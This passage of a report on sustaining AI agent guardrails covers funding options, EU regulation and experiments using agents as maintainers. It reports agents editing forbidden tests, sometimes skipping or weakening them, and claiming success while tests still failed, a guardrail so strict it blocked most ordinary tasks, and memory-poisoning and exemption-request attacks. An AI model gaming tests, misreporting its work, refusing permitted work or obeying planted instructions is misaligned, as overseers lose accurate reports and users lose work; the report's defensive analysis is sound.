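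A shared format does not guarantee that every engine supports every rule, as shown by the filters lost in the conversion to Manifest V3. It also does not reconcile the different names that platforms give their tools. A rule that forbids deletions through `Bash` does nothing in OpenClaw, where the corresponding tool is `exec`. Somebody has to maintain a table that translates each platform's tool names into common terms, and APort's later fixes show how easily it goes out of date. Even Cisco's users had to move their custom rules to new folders in version 7.

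### Built-in and independent guardrails

Google's case for Manifest V3 also supports building guardrails into the platform. Vincent argued that an outside developer shouldn't receive a user's private data if the browser can do the job without sharing it. A guardrail plugin often receives every command and file path, so each plugin is another program that could leak them or be taken over by an attacker, as xz was. A built-in check doesn't require sharing this data with outside developers, and it can act at points that plugins can't access. The platform's developers can also update it in the same release that renames a tool.

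Opponents doubt that a company will police its own product impartially. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected in 2021 that Google controls both the dominant browser and one of the largest advertising networks. After the CrowdStrike failure, Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare, warned regulators against a world where only Microsoft can provide effective security for Windows. The antivirus company ESET supported changes to make Windows more stable but insisted that security products keep the option of kernel access.

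Makers of agent platforms have a conflict of interest too. A strict guardrail interrupts work and makes the agent look less capable, and the company that sells the agent would have to report its own guardrail's failures. It still has some reason to be careful, because a highly publicised accident would harm its reputation. The measurements of ad blocking suggest that third-party tools can still work well when the platform's owner has a conflict of interest. But Google raised its limits only after developers had produced data against them, and dissatisfied users could switch to Firefox or Brave. A company that depends on one agent platform may find it harder to switch.

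Independent guardrails are also useful to companies that run several platforms, because one team can write the policies and read the logs for all of them. But these guardrails need continual repair, as APort and PolicyShield did.

A mixed design seems better than either extreme. The platform would own the interface and carry out the decisions, while outsiders would supply the policies. Brave does this with filter lists. In OpenClaw's version for agents, an outside plugin can register a "trusted tool policy" that runs before the ordinary hooks, provided the user explicitly enables the plugin and the plugin declares each policy in advance. Such a design should accept declared rules for simple prohibitions, which need no outside code, and programs for decisions that depend on earlier events.

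Outside policies should be able to forbid actions but never grant permissions that the platform would refuse. OpenClaw's ordinary hooks already work this way. A plugin can veto a tool call, but it cannot override the sandbox or the platform's own approval rules. A stale or malicious plugin may therefore fail to stop an action, but it can't allow one that the platform blocks.

Under the mixed design, the platform's maker still decides what outside tools can see and block. Microsoft accepted a limit on that power in 2009, when it promised the European Commission that outside security products would get the same access to Windows as its own. Makers of agent platforms could make the same promise and run their built-in guardrails through the public interface. An update that broke outside guardrails would then usually break their own too, so they would have a strong reason to catch the problem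 before release.

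## ROOST, Alpha-Omega and Invariant Labs: ways to pay for upkeep

Suppose a small team maintains a guardrail for five agent platforms, each with four releases a month. Testing the guardrail against every release takes 5 × 4 × 12 = 240 compatibility runs a year. If 10% of the releases break something and each repair takes eight hours, the team spends 192 hours a year on repairs, or almost five working weeks, not counting any work on new attacks.

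These numbers are invented, but a different guess gives a similar total. If all five platforms published updates as often as Claude Code, about five a week, and one in fifty broke the guardrail, the team would spend 208 hours a year on 26 repairs. At $100 an hour, the original estimate of 192 hours comes to $19,200.

Handling reports of flaws could easily take more than that. Poireault (2026), in *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era*, reports that OpenSSL's security inbox went from about nine reports and enquiries a month to roughly 70. At two hours each, nine a month would take 216 hours a year, and 70 would take 1,680, close to a full-time job. According to Alpha-Omega's guide for maintainers, *Handling Your First GHSA*, the people who deal with such reports in open-source projects are mostly unpaid volunteers.

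A company could pay $19,200 without much trouble, but a volunteer would struggle to find five weeks, especially when the platforms set the timing. The money could come from a nonprofit that looks after shared tools, a fund that several companies pay into, or a company that buys the guardrail's maker.

### ROOST, a nonprofit for shared safety tools

Robust Open Online Safety Tools (ROOST), a nonprofit launched in Paris in February 2025, maintains free software for teams who moderate online platforms. ROOST (2025) listed its founding partners as former Google head Eric Schmidt, four companies (Discord, OpenAI, Google and Roblox) and four philanthropic organisations. François, in *Launching ROOST*, put the initial funding at $28 million. McKay, in *Google, OpenAI, Roblox, and Discord Form Child Safety Group*, reported $27 million for the first four years. Over four years, either figure comes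 to about $7 million a year, enough to pay for compatibility repairs to more than 350 guardrails like the one in the example.

ROOST has two main projects. Osprey, which Discord built and donated, applies a safety team's rules to a stream of events, for instance to find groups of spam accounts. Moderators use Coop to review reported content and decide what to do about it. ROOST also runs a community for open safety models, the first of which was OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard. It classifies text according to a policy that the user writes. Such a model could reduce upkeep, because a maintainer can add a new category of harm by editing the policy instead of retraining a classifier. Somebody still has to notice the new category, and a better policy won't help if the model fails to recognise a disguised attack.

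Coop began as a commercial product named Cove. Philanthropic donors paid for ROOST to acquire Cove's technology in July 2025, according to ROOST's *Coop is now a Digital Public Good* (2026). Cove's developers had built it as a service they ran themselves, so ROOST had to rebuild it before other organisations could install it. The first version of Coop came out in February 2026 and version 1.0 in June. More than 50 people have contributed code, documentation, bug reports or reviews. ROOST's *Coop for Kyodo* (2026) reports that a small messaging company runs Coop for $260 a month, 60% less than the alternatives.

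This is roughly what LLM Guard's users could have hoped for when its owner lost interest. Rescuing a tool this way is slow, though. Seven months passed between the purchase and Coop's first release, and an agent guardrail left unmaintained for that long would miss more than a hundred Claude Code updates.

ROOST does not currently maintain guardrails for coding agents. In *How to Deploy AI Agents for Safety*, Shen, Raghunandan and colleagues offer templates for agents that help moderators, such as one that investigates suspicious comments but cannot remove them. Coop's plans for 2027 include AI-assisted review in which a person makes the decisions. ROOST also leaves new detection methods to its partners, so retraining an abandoned prompt-injection classifier would fall outside its current work. ROOST would be better suited to maintaining a shared adapter or a common rule format.

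ROOST's own staff and board decide what it maintains. François explains that it is not a corporate membership organisation, so paying companies don't get votes as members. François's *ROOST Welcomes Inaugural Board of Directors to Guide Mission and Long-Term Governance* introduces a board of seven, one of whom works at Google. A technical committee drawn from across the field advises on design. Funders still have influence through what they donate, such as Discord's Osprey and OpenAI's model.

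If the donors stop giving, users can still run the code for free, but repairs will depend on new money. In May 2026, ROOST had not yet hired any full-time engineers for its development team, and it warned that some later features depended on continued funding. Four years of funding, counted from the launch, would run out in early 2029.

### Alpha-Omega and pooled company money

Alpha-Omega pays for security work on open-source software that many others depend on. It belongs to the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), which is part of the Linux Foundation. According to Alpha-Omega's *2024 Annual Report* (2025), it started in February 2022, and Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft funded it. OpenSSF's *Alpha-Omega 2023 Annual Report* (2024) calls the three companies its continuing stakeholders and credits this arrangement for quick decisions. In practice, the companies that pay have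 a large say in which projects get help.

AI companies joined them in 2026. On 17 March, the Linux Foundation (2026) announced $12.5 million in funding from Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, GitHub, Google, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI, which Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF would manage. The main reason was the large number of vulnerability reports that AI tools produce. Some of the donors make those tools, so they are helping to pay for work that their own products create for maintainers. By the time of the announcement, Alpha-Omega had made over 70 grants totalling more than $20 million.

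Greg Kroah-Hartman, a maintainer of the Linux kernel, warned in the same announcement that "grant funding alone is not going to help solve the problem". Maintainers also need people to sort the reports. Since May 2026, Alpha-Omega has therefore paid for security engineers in residence, who work inside open-source communities instead of sending them findings from outside. Alpha-Omega's *SEIRs* reports 26 engineers in 11 communities, including those around Rust, PHP, Node.js and the Linux kernel. They check whether reported flaws are real before maintainers have to read about them, and help write the fixes.

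Alpha-Omega expects the engineers to confirm, sort or fix about 7,300 findings in six months. This figure is an unaudited projection from two-week surveys of the engineers. That is about 11 findings per engineer per week, which is plausible if many are duplicates or mistakes.

Drupal, a system for managing websites, issued 256 security advisories in the five months from June 2026, more than in the previous two and a half years combined. The paid engineers helped its volunteers cope, but the count mostly reflects how many flaws AI tools now find. The count alone doesn't show whether, without the engineers, Drupal would have issued fewer advisories and left more flaws unfixed, or volunteers would have done the same work more slowly.

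The first contracts lasted six months, and Alpha-Omega has renewed the programme once, for another six. Without another renewal, the communities will lose these engineers around May 2027, but the reports will presumably keep coming. The Erlang Ecosystem Foundation, whose published vulnerabilities rose from one in January to 80 in August, has said the work needs sustained funding.

None of the 11 communities maintains agent guardrails. Alpha-Omega looks for software that a lot of other software depends on, and few guardrails qualify. But the same arrangement could work for guardrails. If compatibility repairs took 192 hours a year per guardrail, one engineer working 1,700 hours a year could handle them for about nine guardrails.

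### What Snyk kept from Invariant Labs

Invariant Labs was an agent-security company from ETH Zurich, a Swiss university. Snyk, which sells tools for finding flaws in code, announced its purchase of the company on 24 June 2025. Snyk (2025) listed four Invariant products. Guardrails applied security rules to an agent's messages and tool calls. Gateway sat between agents and model providers and could enforce those rules. Explorer displayed records of what an agent had done. MCP-scan checked tool servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. It looked for problems such as malicious instructions hidden in a tool's description.

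MCP-scan survived under a new name, Agent Scan. Agent Scan's repository dates from 7 April 2025, eleven weeks before the purchase, according to Ecosyste.ms, and the program still stores its results in a folder named `.mcp-scan`. Snyk has extended it to agent skills and to 13 agent products, including Claude Code, Cursor and OpenClaw. In late August 2026, the repository had eight open issues and its latest recorded change was three days old. Fourteen months after the sale, the tool was in much better condition than LLM Guard was at the same point after Palo Alto Networks bought Protect AI.

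Users have become more dependent on Snyk, however. According to Snyk's May 2026 instructions, a user needs a Snyk account and an access token to run a scan. The program performs some checks locally, but for others it sends tool names and descriptions, and any skills, to Snyk's servers. Its background mode, which scans a company's computers at regular intervals, reports to Snyk's commercial product Evo. Snyk accepts bug reports and suggestions from outsiders, but not code.

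The licence lets anyone copy the program, but a fork wouldn't include the checks that run on Snyk's servers. If Snyk switched those servers off, a new maintainer would have to replace the checks. An open licence therefore protects users less when a tool depends on its maker's online service.

The Guardrails library has no visible role in Agent Scan. In 2025, MCP-scan also had a proxy mode that could watch an agent's traffic and block tool calls under Guardrails rules. The 2026 instructions describe only scanning and inspection, which don't stop an agent's actions as it works. In its announcement, Snyk promised that Guardrails would improve its real-time defences, but it didn't promise to maintain the library for outside users. Anyone who still uses the library should check its recent commits and test that it blocks a forbidden tool call in a live run before relying on it.

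Snyk's choice makes commercial sense because a scanner that finds problems on a company's computers leads naturally to a paid product for managing them, while a free library that blocks bad tool calls gives its users less reason to buy anything. A company that acquires a tool will tend to maintain the parts that bring in customers, which may not be the parts existing users rely on most.

### Promptfoo and purchase by an AI lab

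In March 2026, OpenAI agreed to buy Promptfoo, the maker of an open-source program that tests AI applications for prompt injection and other faults. Developers use the program to check whether guardrails work. Security Boulevard's *OpenAI Acquires Security Startup Promptfoo to Fortify AI Agents* (2026) reports that investors had valued the company at $119 million and that OpenAI did not disclose the price.

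OpenAI planned to build Promptfoo's technology into Frontier, its platform for companies that run AI agents. In *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI*, the founders, Webster and D'Angelo, promised that the program would remain open source and that they would keep serving existing users. They reported 130,000 active developers a month.

An AI lab can afford to maintain a tool like Promptfoo indefinitely, and its engineers learn about changes to its own models and platform before anyone else. But OpenAI now decides which features come first, and Promptfoo's users also test models from OpenAI's competitors. Support for those models could get worse without anyone deciding to drop it if fixes for OpenAI's products take priority. If Promptfoo keeps publishing unflattering results about OpenAI's models, as it did before the sale, users will have some evidence of its independence.

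Twitter made a similar purchase in 2018, when it bought Smyte, a service for fighting abuse, and cut off Smyte's other customers almost at once. François recalls that Discord was one of them, and that losing access convinced it of the need for open tools. Promptfoo's users are safer, since they can keep running the copy they have, but they would need to find someone else to update it.

### Public money, donations and paid editions

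Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency, which began in 2022 as the Sovereign Tech Fund, uses federal money to pay for work on open-source software. It usually signs contracts for specific tasks, such as improving tests or replacing old code. In 2023, for example, it committed €1 million to GNOME, a desktop environment for Linux. It has also started a fellowship that pays individual maintainers for their continuing work.

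The agency's staff choose the projects and prefer basic components that many programs use. A guardrail for one agent platform would probably not qualify, but a shared conformance test might. Public money is less exposed to a change in one company's strategy, but it depends on the federal budget, and a new government may have other priorities.

Donations leave decisions with the maintainers, but the sums are usually small. The $2,000 a year that OpenSSL received in donations before Heartbleed would have covered about a tenth of the repairs in the example. Some donors give more. For example, *Four Years of Momentum* (Weber-Mendez and Gran, 2026) announces a $100,000 grant from Craig Newmark's foundation to the Internet Security Research Group, which replaces error-prone code in widely used programs. It was the fourth such grant in four years, but the group can count on the money only one year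 at a time.

With a paid edition, subscriptions pay for the upkeep. In the example, 16 customers paying $100 a month each would cover the repairs. Customers influence what the developer maintains, and a contract can require the developer to fix incompatibilities within a set number of days or give a year's notice before ending maintenance. Users of the free edition get no such promise. The developer may also reserve the most valuable parts, such as the newest attack patterns, for paying customers.

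### Evidence on whether payment helps

Most funders report how much they spent and what the recipients did. GitHub's *Securing the AI software supply chain* (2026), for example, describes a fund that gave $1.38 million to 138 projects. The projects' maintainers published 191 vulnerability records and dealt with more than 600 leaked passwords and keys. Nearly all projects in the latest round finished with GitHub's main security features switched on. GitHub gives no figures for similar projects that received nothing, so it isn't clear how much of this the money caused.

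Independent studies have found little evidence that small payments lead to lasting increases in open-source activity. In *How to Not Get Rich*, Overney and colleagues (2020) identified 25,885 GitHub projects that asked for donations and found no clear evidence that receiving them changed how active a project was. *Who, What, Why and How?* (2022) examined 22,515 sponsorships of 8,028 maintainers through GitHub Sponsors, a service that lets people pay developers directly. Sponsorship was followed by a small, short-lived increase in activity, and most maintainers received less than they had expected.

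*Incentivizing Innovation in Open Source* (Conti et al., 2023) used a stronger design. It drew on data from about 100,000 GitHub users and compared how the activity of different groups changed after GitHub Sponsors began. Developers who signed up became more productive, even though signing up paid nothing. Those who then received money, whatever the amount, created fewer new projects and did less work for the community, but their coding effort did not fall.

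Fewer new projects would not hurt a guardrail and might even help it, but less community work would be a problem because maintainers learn about bypasses from users' reports, and somebody has to answer them. A funder could reduce this risk by paying explicitly for answering reports and reviewing changes.

A 2024 Tidelift survey of more than 400 maintainers had a more favourable result. Paid maintainers were 55% more likely than unpaid ones to follow important security and maintenance practices. But Tidelift's business was paying maintainers to follow such practices, and well-run projects may also find it easier to attract money. The survey doesn't show what would happen if unpaid maintainers began to be paid.

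None of these studies tested a reliable salary, which is what a guardrail's maintainer would need, and OpenSSL's recovery after Heartbleed had too many other possible causes to show how much a salary helps. A salary would probably have more effect than occasional donations because it lets someone give up other work, but how much more is unknown.

A funder could test whether payment improves upkeep by paying a randomly chosen half of suitable applicants for a year. It would then compare the share of guardrails in each group that passed a live denial test within a week of each platform update. If payment raised that share from 50% to 70%, about 93 projects in each group would be enough to detect the difference reliably. GitHub's fund has already paid more than 93 projects.

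### One-off grants and continuing pay

The size of a grant is a poor guide to whether it suits a guardrail, so the following table converts three programmes' average payments into years of compatibility repairs at the example's cost of $19,200 a year. The figures for OpenSSF's technical projects come from OpenSSF's *2025 Annual Report* (2026), and those for Alpha-Omega from OpenSSF (2026).

| Programme | Total | Projects | Average | Years of repairs |
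|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub's fund, all rounds | $1.38 million | 138 | $10,000 | 0.5 |
| OpenSSF technical projects, 2025 | $663,248 | 14 | $47,000 | 2.5 |
| Alpha-Omega, 2025 | $5.8 million | 14 | $414,000 | 22 |

But few maintainers could spend a grant this way, because most funders want results within months. A one-off grant is better for work that has an end, such as building an automated denial test or a shared adapter. If a $50,000 adapter halved the time needed for each repair, it would save one guardrail $9,600 a year and take more than five years to pay for itself. If ten guardrails used it, it would pay for itself in just over six months.

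The remaining repairs need continuing pay, even if the amount is small. A maintainer on a retainer of 16 hours a month can respond when a platform changes, while one who spent last year's grant on an audit may have another job. Funders who can't commit for long can at least promise notice before they stop paying. Six months would give a guardrail's users time to find another sponsor or switch tools.

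### What the Cyber Resilience Act requires

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act gives some companies a legal reason to pay for upkeep. It covers software and connected devices sold or otherwise supplied commercially in the EU. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report severe security incidents and vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting. For each vulnerability, they must send a first warning within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. Most other duties begin on 11 December 2027.

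From then on, a manufacturer must handle vulnerabilities and provide security updates throughout a product's support period, which must be at least five years unless people are likely to use the product for less time. A company that sells a guardrail could therefore no longer stop fixing vulnerabilities a year after release just because its strategy had changed. It might still justify a support period shorter than five years if the agent platform was unlikely to last that long. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

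Manufacturers are also responsible for the components they get from others. If a company's security gateway contains an open-source detector, the company must take due care in choosing it. If the company finds a vulnerability in the detector, it must tell the maintainer and share any fix it has written. If the maintainer has left, the company must still address the vulnerability in its own product. Paying a maintainer may be cheaper than repairing the detector alone, although the company can also replace it.

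The act has lighter rules for open-source software stewards, organisations such as foundations that give lasting support to open-source software intended for commercial use. A steward must have a documented security policy, cooperate with the authorities and report certain vulnerabilities and incidents, but it can't be fined under the act. These duties apply from December 2027. ROOST could well count as a steward for Coop. The act doesn't require stewards to fund anyone or to guarantee five years of updates.

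The act doesn't cover volunteers who publish a guardrail without any commercial activity, even if they accept donations without aiming for a profit. Many of the hooks that people install for their agents come from such volunteers, who are free to stop maintaining them at any time.

Even for commercial guardrails, the act covers only part of the upkeep. It doesn't expressly require a product to keep working after another company's updates. If a platform changes its answer format and a guardrail's denials stop taking effect, the authorities might treat that as a vulnerability or as an ordinary incompatibility. The duty to report exploited vulnerabilities would apply only if an attacker had exploited the fault. It is also unclear whether a classifier that misses a new kind of prompt injection has a vulnerability or is just less accurate than its buyers would like. Until regulators or courts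 settle these questions, customers who need such repairs should require them in the contract.

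## RepoRescue and related experiments: AI agents as maintainers

If AI agents could make most compatibility repairs, the 192 hours a year in the funding example would shrink to the time needed to review them, and losing a maintainer would matter much less. Experiments from 2026 show that agents can already do much of this work. But a guardrail's maintainers also decide what to block. To do that, agents still need people to find and confirm new attacks.

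### Repairing projects that no longer run

*RepoRescue* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on old software that had stopped working because other software had changed. Its 193 Python and 122 Java projects pass their tests in their original environment but fail them in a modern one. All the Java projects and 47 of the Python ones had gone at least a year without a commit. The other 146 were snapshots of active Python projects, taken just before their maintainers fixed a compatibility problem.

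Each agent received a project and the modern environment, with no description of the fault. It could change the source code, but not the tests or the dependencies. A repair succeeded if no test failed and about as many tests passed as in the original environment.

Five systems tried the Python projects. GPT-5.2 ran in OpenAI's Codex, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, GLM-5, Kimi K2.5 and MiniMax M2.5 ran in Claude Code. At first, the researchers told the agents not to edit tests but didn't block them from doing so. They then removed any such edits and reran the original tests. They also repeated the experiment for GLM-5 and Kimi with test edits blocked.

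| System | Repaired, counting all edits | Repaired, after removing test edits | Repaired, with test edits blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 in Codex | 51.8% | 49.7% | Not tried |
| GLM-5 in Claude Code | 51.3% | 24.4% | 29.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 in Claude Code | 44.6% | 22.8% | 41.5% |

Sonnet and MiniMax also relied heavily on forbidden edits. Removing these edits cut the success rates of the four Claude Code systems from 37–51% to 20–24%. For comparison, pyupgrade, a conventional program that rewrites outdated Python code, repaired 14.5%. On Java, GPT-5.2 repaired 71.3% without relying on test edits, although the researchers had already modernised the projects' build settings.

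About 90% of the forbidden edits were plausible updates, such as moving tests from an obsolete testing framework to a current one, rather than attempts to cheat. The rest skipped or weakened failing tests. But even a well-meant edit to a guardrail's tests is risky, because it can make a denial test pass while the guardrail still blocks nothing. Preventing test edits also led to better repairs. Kimi had relied on test edits in 43 projects, and it repaired 24 of those projects properly once it could no longer change the tests.

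Software that passed its original tests did not always work. Lin and colleagues examined 34 unmaintained Python projects that had passed, and only 22 worked in realistic use. Of those 22, only 12 (about a quarter of the 47 unmaintained projects) had a patch that fixed the compatibility problem and showed no faults in a further search for bugs. One of the new faults was code that caught every kind of error and carried on. In a hook, this could allow an action when the check crashes, as happened in Cursor on Windows.

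A hook should be easier to repair than most of these projects, because it is often a single script. The systems repaired 72% to 90% of the projects that needed changes only within single files. These rates are too high for such projects in general, because the researchers classified projects by looking at successful repairs. GPT-5.2 repaired all fourteen projects that needed coordinated changes throughout the code, and no other system repaired more than two of them.

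Agents were also unreliable judges of their own work. In an estimated 32% to 76% of failed sessions, depending on the system, the agent's final message was optimistic even though tests were still failing.

Two later experiments on updating dependencies had similar results. In *Update from Hell* (2026), the best agent completed about half of the upgrades (95% confidence interval 42.5% to 56.1%). *VulnBump* (2026) asked agents to remove vulnerable dependencies. Claude Code, working without a vulnerability scanner, failed 124 times, and in 107 of those cases a new scan was the first check to reveal the problem. It often chose a small, safe upgrade that fixed only some of the vulnerabilities. The project still worked, so a user without a scanner would have had no reason to suspect that others remained.

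### Noticing that a repair is needed

An agent can't repair a hook until someone notices that it no longer fits the platform. *Skill Drift Is Contract Violation* (Fan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) presents SkillGuard, a program that looks for this kind of mismatch in agents' stored skills. A skill may be a page of instructions for deploying a service, with package versions and web addresses that were correct when somebody wrote it.

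SkillGuard draws up a contract for each skill, listing the external conditions the skill needs to work. Suppose a skill installs version 2.1 of a package and links to a tutorial. The skill fails if the package's maintainers withdraw that version, but it still works if the tutorial moves. SkillGuard collects such details by searching for common text patterns, then uses a language model to find others and to decide which ones the skill depends on, and checks only those.

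This selection prevents most false alarms. In 599 cases where nothing relevant had changed, SkillGuard raised none, while a checker that tested every address and version had a false alarm rate of 40%. On known changes, SkillGuard had 100% precision with all five language models tested. Its recall ranged from 24% with the worst model to 76% with the best, Qwen3.6-Plus.

The researchers also ran it on 49 real skills without telling it what had changed. It flagged 14, of which 12 were outdated according to labels fixed in advance (86% precision). It missed 10 of the 22 outdated skills (55% recall). Those 10 were among the 35 skills it did not flag, so the absence of an alert is weak evidence that a skill still works.

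The alerts are useful for repairs. When Fan and colleagues told a model only that a skill was stale, it fixed 10% of the skills in one round, compared with 78% when they gave it the broken part of the contract. With a plain description of the change, it fixed 60%, and the sample was too small to show that the contract helped more than the description.

For a Claude Code hook, the contract would include the event `PreToolUse`, the tool name `Bash`, the input field that holds the command, and the reply fields `hookSpecificOutput` and `permissionDecision`. An extractor would have to read both the hook's script and the settings file, since each holds part of the contract. It would also need a reliable description of what the installed version of Claude Code accepts. SkillGuard's live checks use sources such as package registries and web addresses, which do not contain this information. Ideally,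 the platform's developers would publish that description in machine-readable form with every release.

The checker should compare the hook with the current format, not just with a list of recent changes. Patchwork's answer format was wrong from the start, so a list of changes would not have revealed the error. Even checking against a full description of the format would not catch a field that keeps its name but changes its meaning, as OpenClaw's `builtinScan` did.

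Changes to data formats are also among the hardest for SkillGuard. In one breakdown of results with Qwen3.6-Plus, it detected all eight changes of web address or version, but only three of five changes to data formats. It detected two of three changes to login methods, and the model repaired none of them. These samples are tiny, but they suggest that a contract check can't replace a live denial test. The check would be most useful after a failed test, to show the repairer which field to change.

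### Agents that write and audit guardrail tools

An agent can also write the checks themselves. *Cumulative and Audited Guardrail Tool Evolution for LLM Agent Safety* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes EVOLVE, a system that builds a library of small guardrail programs as it works. A builder agent reads the user's request and the planned actions and identifies any risk. If a check is needed, the agent writes a Python function that returns "true" when it detects that risk. If the library already has a similar function, another agent merges the two.

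An auditor agent then checks the code for ten kinds of known weakness, such as letting an attacker insert commands or writing private data to a log. It can repair a faulty tool up to three times, and the system discards any tool that still fails. The auditor also makes the final decision on whether the planned actions are safe.

The researchers tested EVOLVE with DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-4o, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on three sets of safe and unsafe agent behaviour. EVOLVE had the highest F1 score in all 12 combinations of model and set, between 0.86 and 0.92, and was on average 22% ahead of the next-best method.

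In a separate test on 252 cases, GPT-4o recognised about 98% of unsafe behaviour without any tools, but only 62.6% of its alerts were correct. Adding the library of tools reduced false alarms, raising that figure to 74.3%, but hardly changed how much unsafe behaviour GPT-4o caught. The tools had been built from the same 252 cases, so the result doesn't show how well they would handle new ones.

Many of the generated tools were themselves insecure. Four security researchers who had not worked on EVOLVE examined samples of 120 tools from before the audit and 120 from after it, for each set of cases:

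| Test set | Vulnerable before audit | Vulnerable after audit |
|---|---|---|
| R-Judge | 32 (26.7%) | 10 (8.3%) |
| ASSEBench | 29 (24.2%) | 9 (7.5%) |
| AgentHarm | 25 (20.8%) | 7 (5.8%) |

Overall, the audit cut the share of vulnerable tools from 24% to 7%, which is still a lot for security software. Instructions alone were not enough to make the code secure, since the builder model had been told to avoid all ten weaknesses. The auditing model also missed 12 of the 86 vulnerable tools that the human reviewers found before the audit.

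The auditor runs on the same language model as the builder, with different instructions, so it is less independent than its name implies. It checks the code's logic and the ten weaknesses, but it doesn't try new attacks on the tool. One of the published tools searches an agent's actions for phrases such as "bypass security" and "remove audit trail". The command `rm /var/log/audit.log` contains none of its phrases, so the tool would let the agent delete the audit log. EVOLVE's auditor might still reject the action, but a team that copied only the tool wouldn't have that protection.

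### Why deciding what to block is harder

A compatibility repair has a clear goal because the old tests or a live denial test can show whether it worked. But tests can't determine what a guardrail should block. For example, whether an agent may email a customer list to a supplier depends on the company's contracts and on who asked. A detector can at least be tested on known attacks, but someone has to supply those attacks.

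In *Beyond Handcrafted Security*, Ruan, Li and colleagues (2026) let agents rewrite a guardrail after seeing records of successful attacks. In one experiment, attackers planted false instructions in an agent's stored memory, and 63.9% of attacks succeeded at first. Five rounds of changes by Claude Opus 4.6 reduced that to 7.7%. GPT-5.5 reduced it to 20.3%, but its guardrail was so strict that the agent completed only 7.2% of users' tasks during attacks, down from 57.8%. The agent still completed 94.9% of tasks without an attack, so a test on ordinary work would not have revealed the problem.

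*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* describes how agents help maintain Sangfor's guardrail, which began missing new threats within three months of its release. The company's security staff confirm each new threat and supply at least 30 examples. Agents then write about 4,000 training samples, check them and retrain the model. In two months, this process dealt with 14 of 15 new threats. Staff had to take over the other one, an attack in a language for which the agents produced poor training data.

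Each threat took about two hours of human work, compared with 40 to 90 hours when staff did everything. At 15 threats every two months, that is 180 hours of work a year instead of at least 3,600. By Sangfor's own figures, keeping a detector current could take about as much human time as the compatibility repairs in the funding example. A volunteer would still need the attack data, as well as the hardware for retraining, which took about six hours each time on eight high-end processors.

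Sangfor could let the process start automatically, but it keeps the human confirmation because an attacker might otherwise feed in misleading examples and teach the guardrail to accept an attack. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) searches for new research on jailbreaks, for example every week, and updates its knowledge without human involvement. This could help an abandoned detector keep up with published attacks, but not with those that only its users have encountered. Sangfor mostly learned about new kinds of harmful content from customers.

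The success rates for compatibility repairs probably understate what the best current models can do. Lin and colleagues used GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and one of EVOLVE's four models, GPT-4o, dates from 2024. Stronger models released since then, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, should be better at coordinating changes across many files and at writing secure code. But a stronger model will still lack information about attacks that nobody has reported and about which risks a particular company accepts.

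### Who reviews and releases the changes

Agents can write repairs faster than people can review them, and many changes already go unreviewed. *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure* (2026) found that between 43% and 56% of agent-written proposals to change both a program and its deployment had no outside review. Half of these were merged into the project in under 31 minutes. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) notes that open-source projects have responded with policies that generally allow AI help but require that it be disclosed and that a person take responsibility.

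Studies disagree about how risky this is. *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (Xia and Miller, 2026) found that agent-written code later needed significantly more corrections than human code and introduced more security weaknesses. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) compared 37,623 agent-written and human changes from December 2024 to July 2025 and found fewer warning signs of insecure code in the agents' changes. Developers reversed 6.1% of Codex's changes, about half the human rate. The results varied by agent, and developers may give agents easier tasks, so neither study shows how safe an agent-written change to a guardrail would be.

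*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that agents should take over routine review, partly because open-source projects die when maintainers run out of time for it. Maintainers do need the help, since Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026) reports that some projects now receive hundreds of bug reports at once. The proposal still requires human approval for high-risk changes, which surely include changes to what a guardrail allows.

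It seems reasonable for a guardrail's maintainers to release an agent's change automatically if it only updates the code that connects the guardrail to the platform and passes live tests of both forbidden and harmless actions. The agent must not be able to edit those tests. A person should approve any change that affects the rules, especially one that adds an exemption. An attacker could request an exemption in a bug report about a false alarm, and an agent that reads such reports may comply.

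Passing a test is also a poor substitute for approval when a model can pass despite having become worse at detecting some threats. Sangfor's process can accept a new model whose score on an older threat has dropped by up to five points. That may be acceptable if the new model stops a new attack, but a bank that depends on the older protection might disagree. Sangfor still reviews each version before release.

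A maintainer working alone could use an AI reviewer as a first check. Kubernetes' *Open source maintainership in the age of AI* (2026) reports mostly positive feedback on one such tool, CodeRabbit, which comments on changes before a maintainer looks at them. An AI reviewer might catch an error handler that allows an agent's action when the safety tool crashes. It does not replace a second maintainer, because a person still has to take responsibility for the release.

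If the maintainer has left, that responsibility passes to the users. A programmer could ask Claude Code to repair the abandoned hook that restricts it, but the agent would then be rewriting its own limits. It is safer to have the agent work on a separate copy, without permission to change the installed hook or its tests. The programmer can then read the changes, run the denial tests and install the new version by hand.
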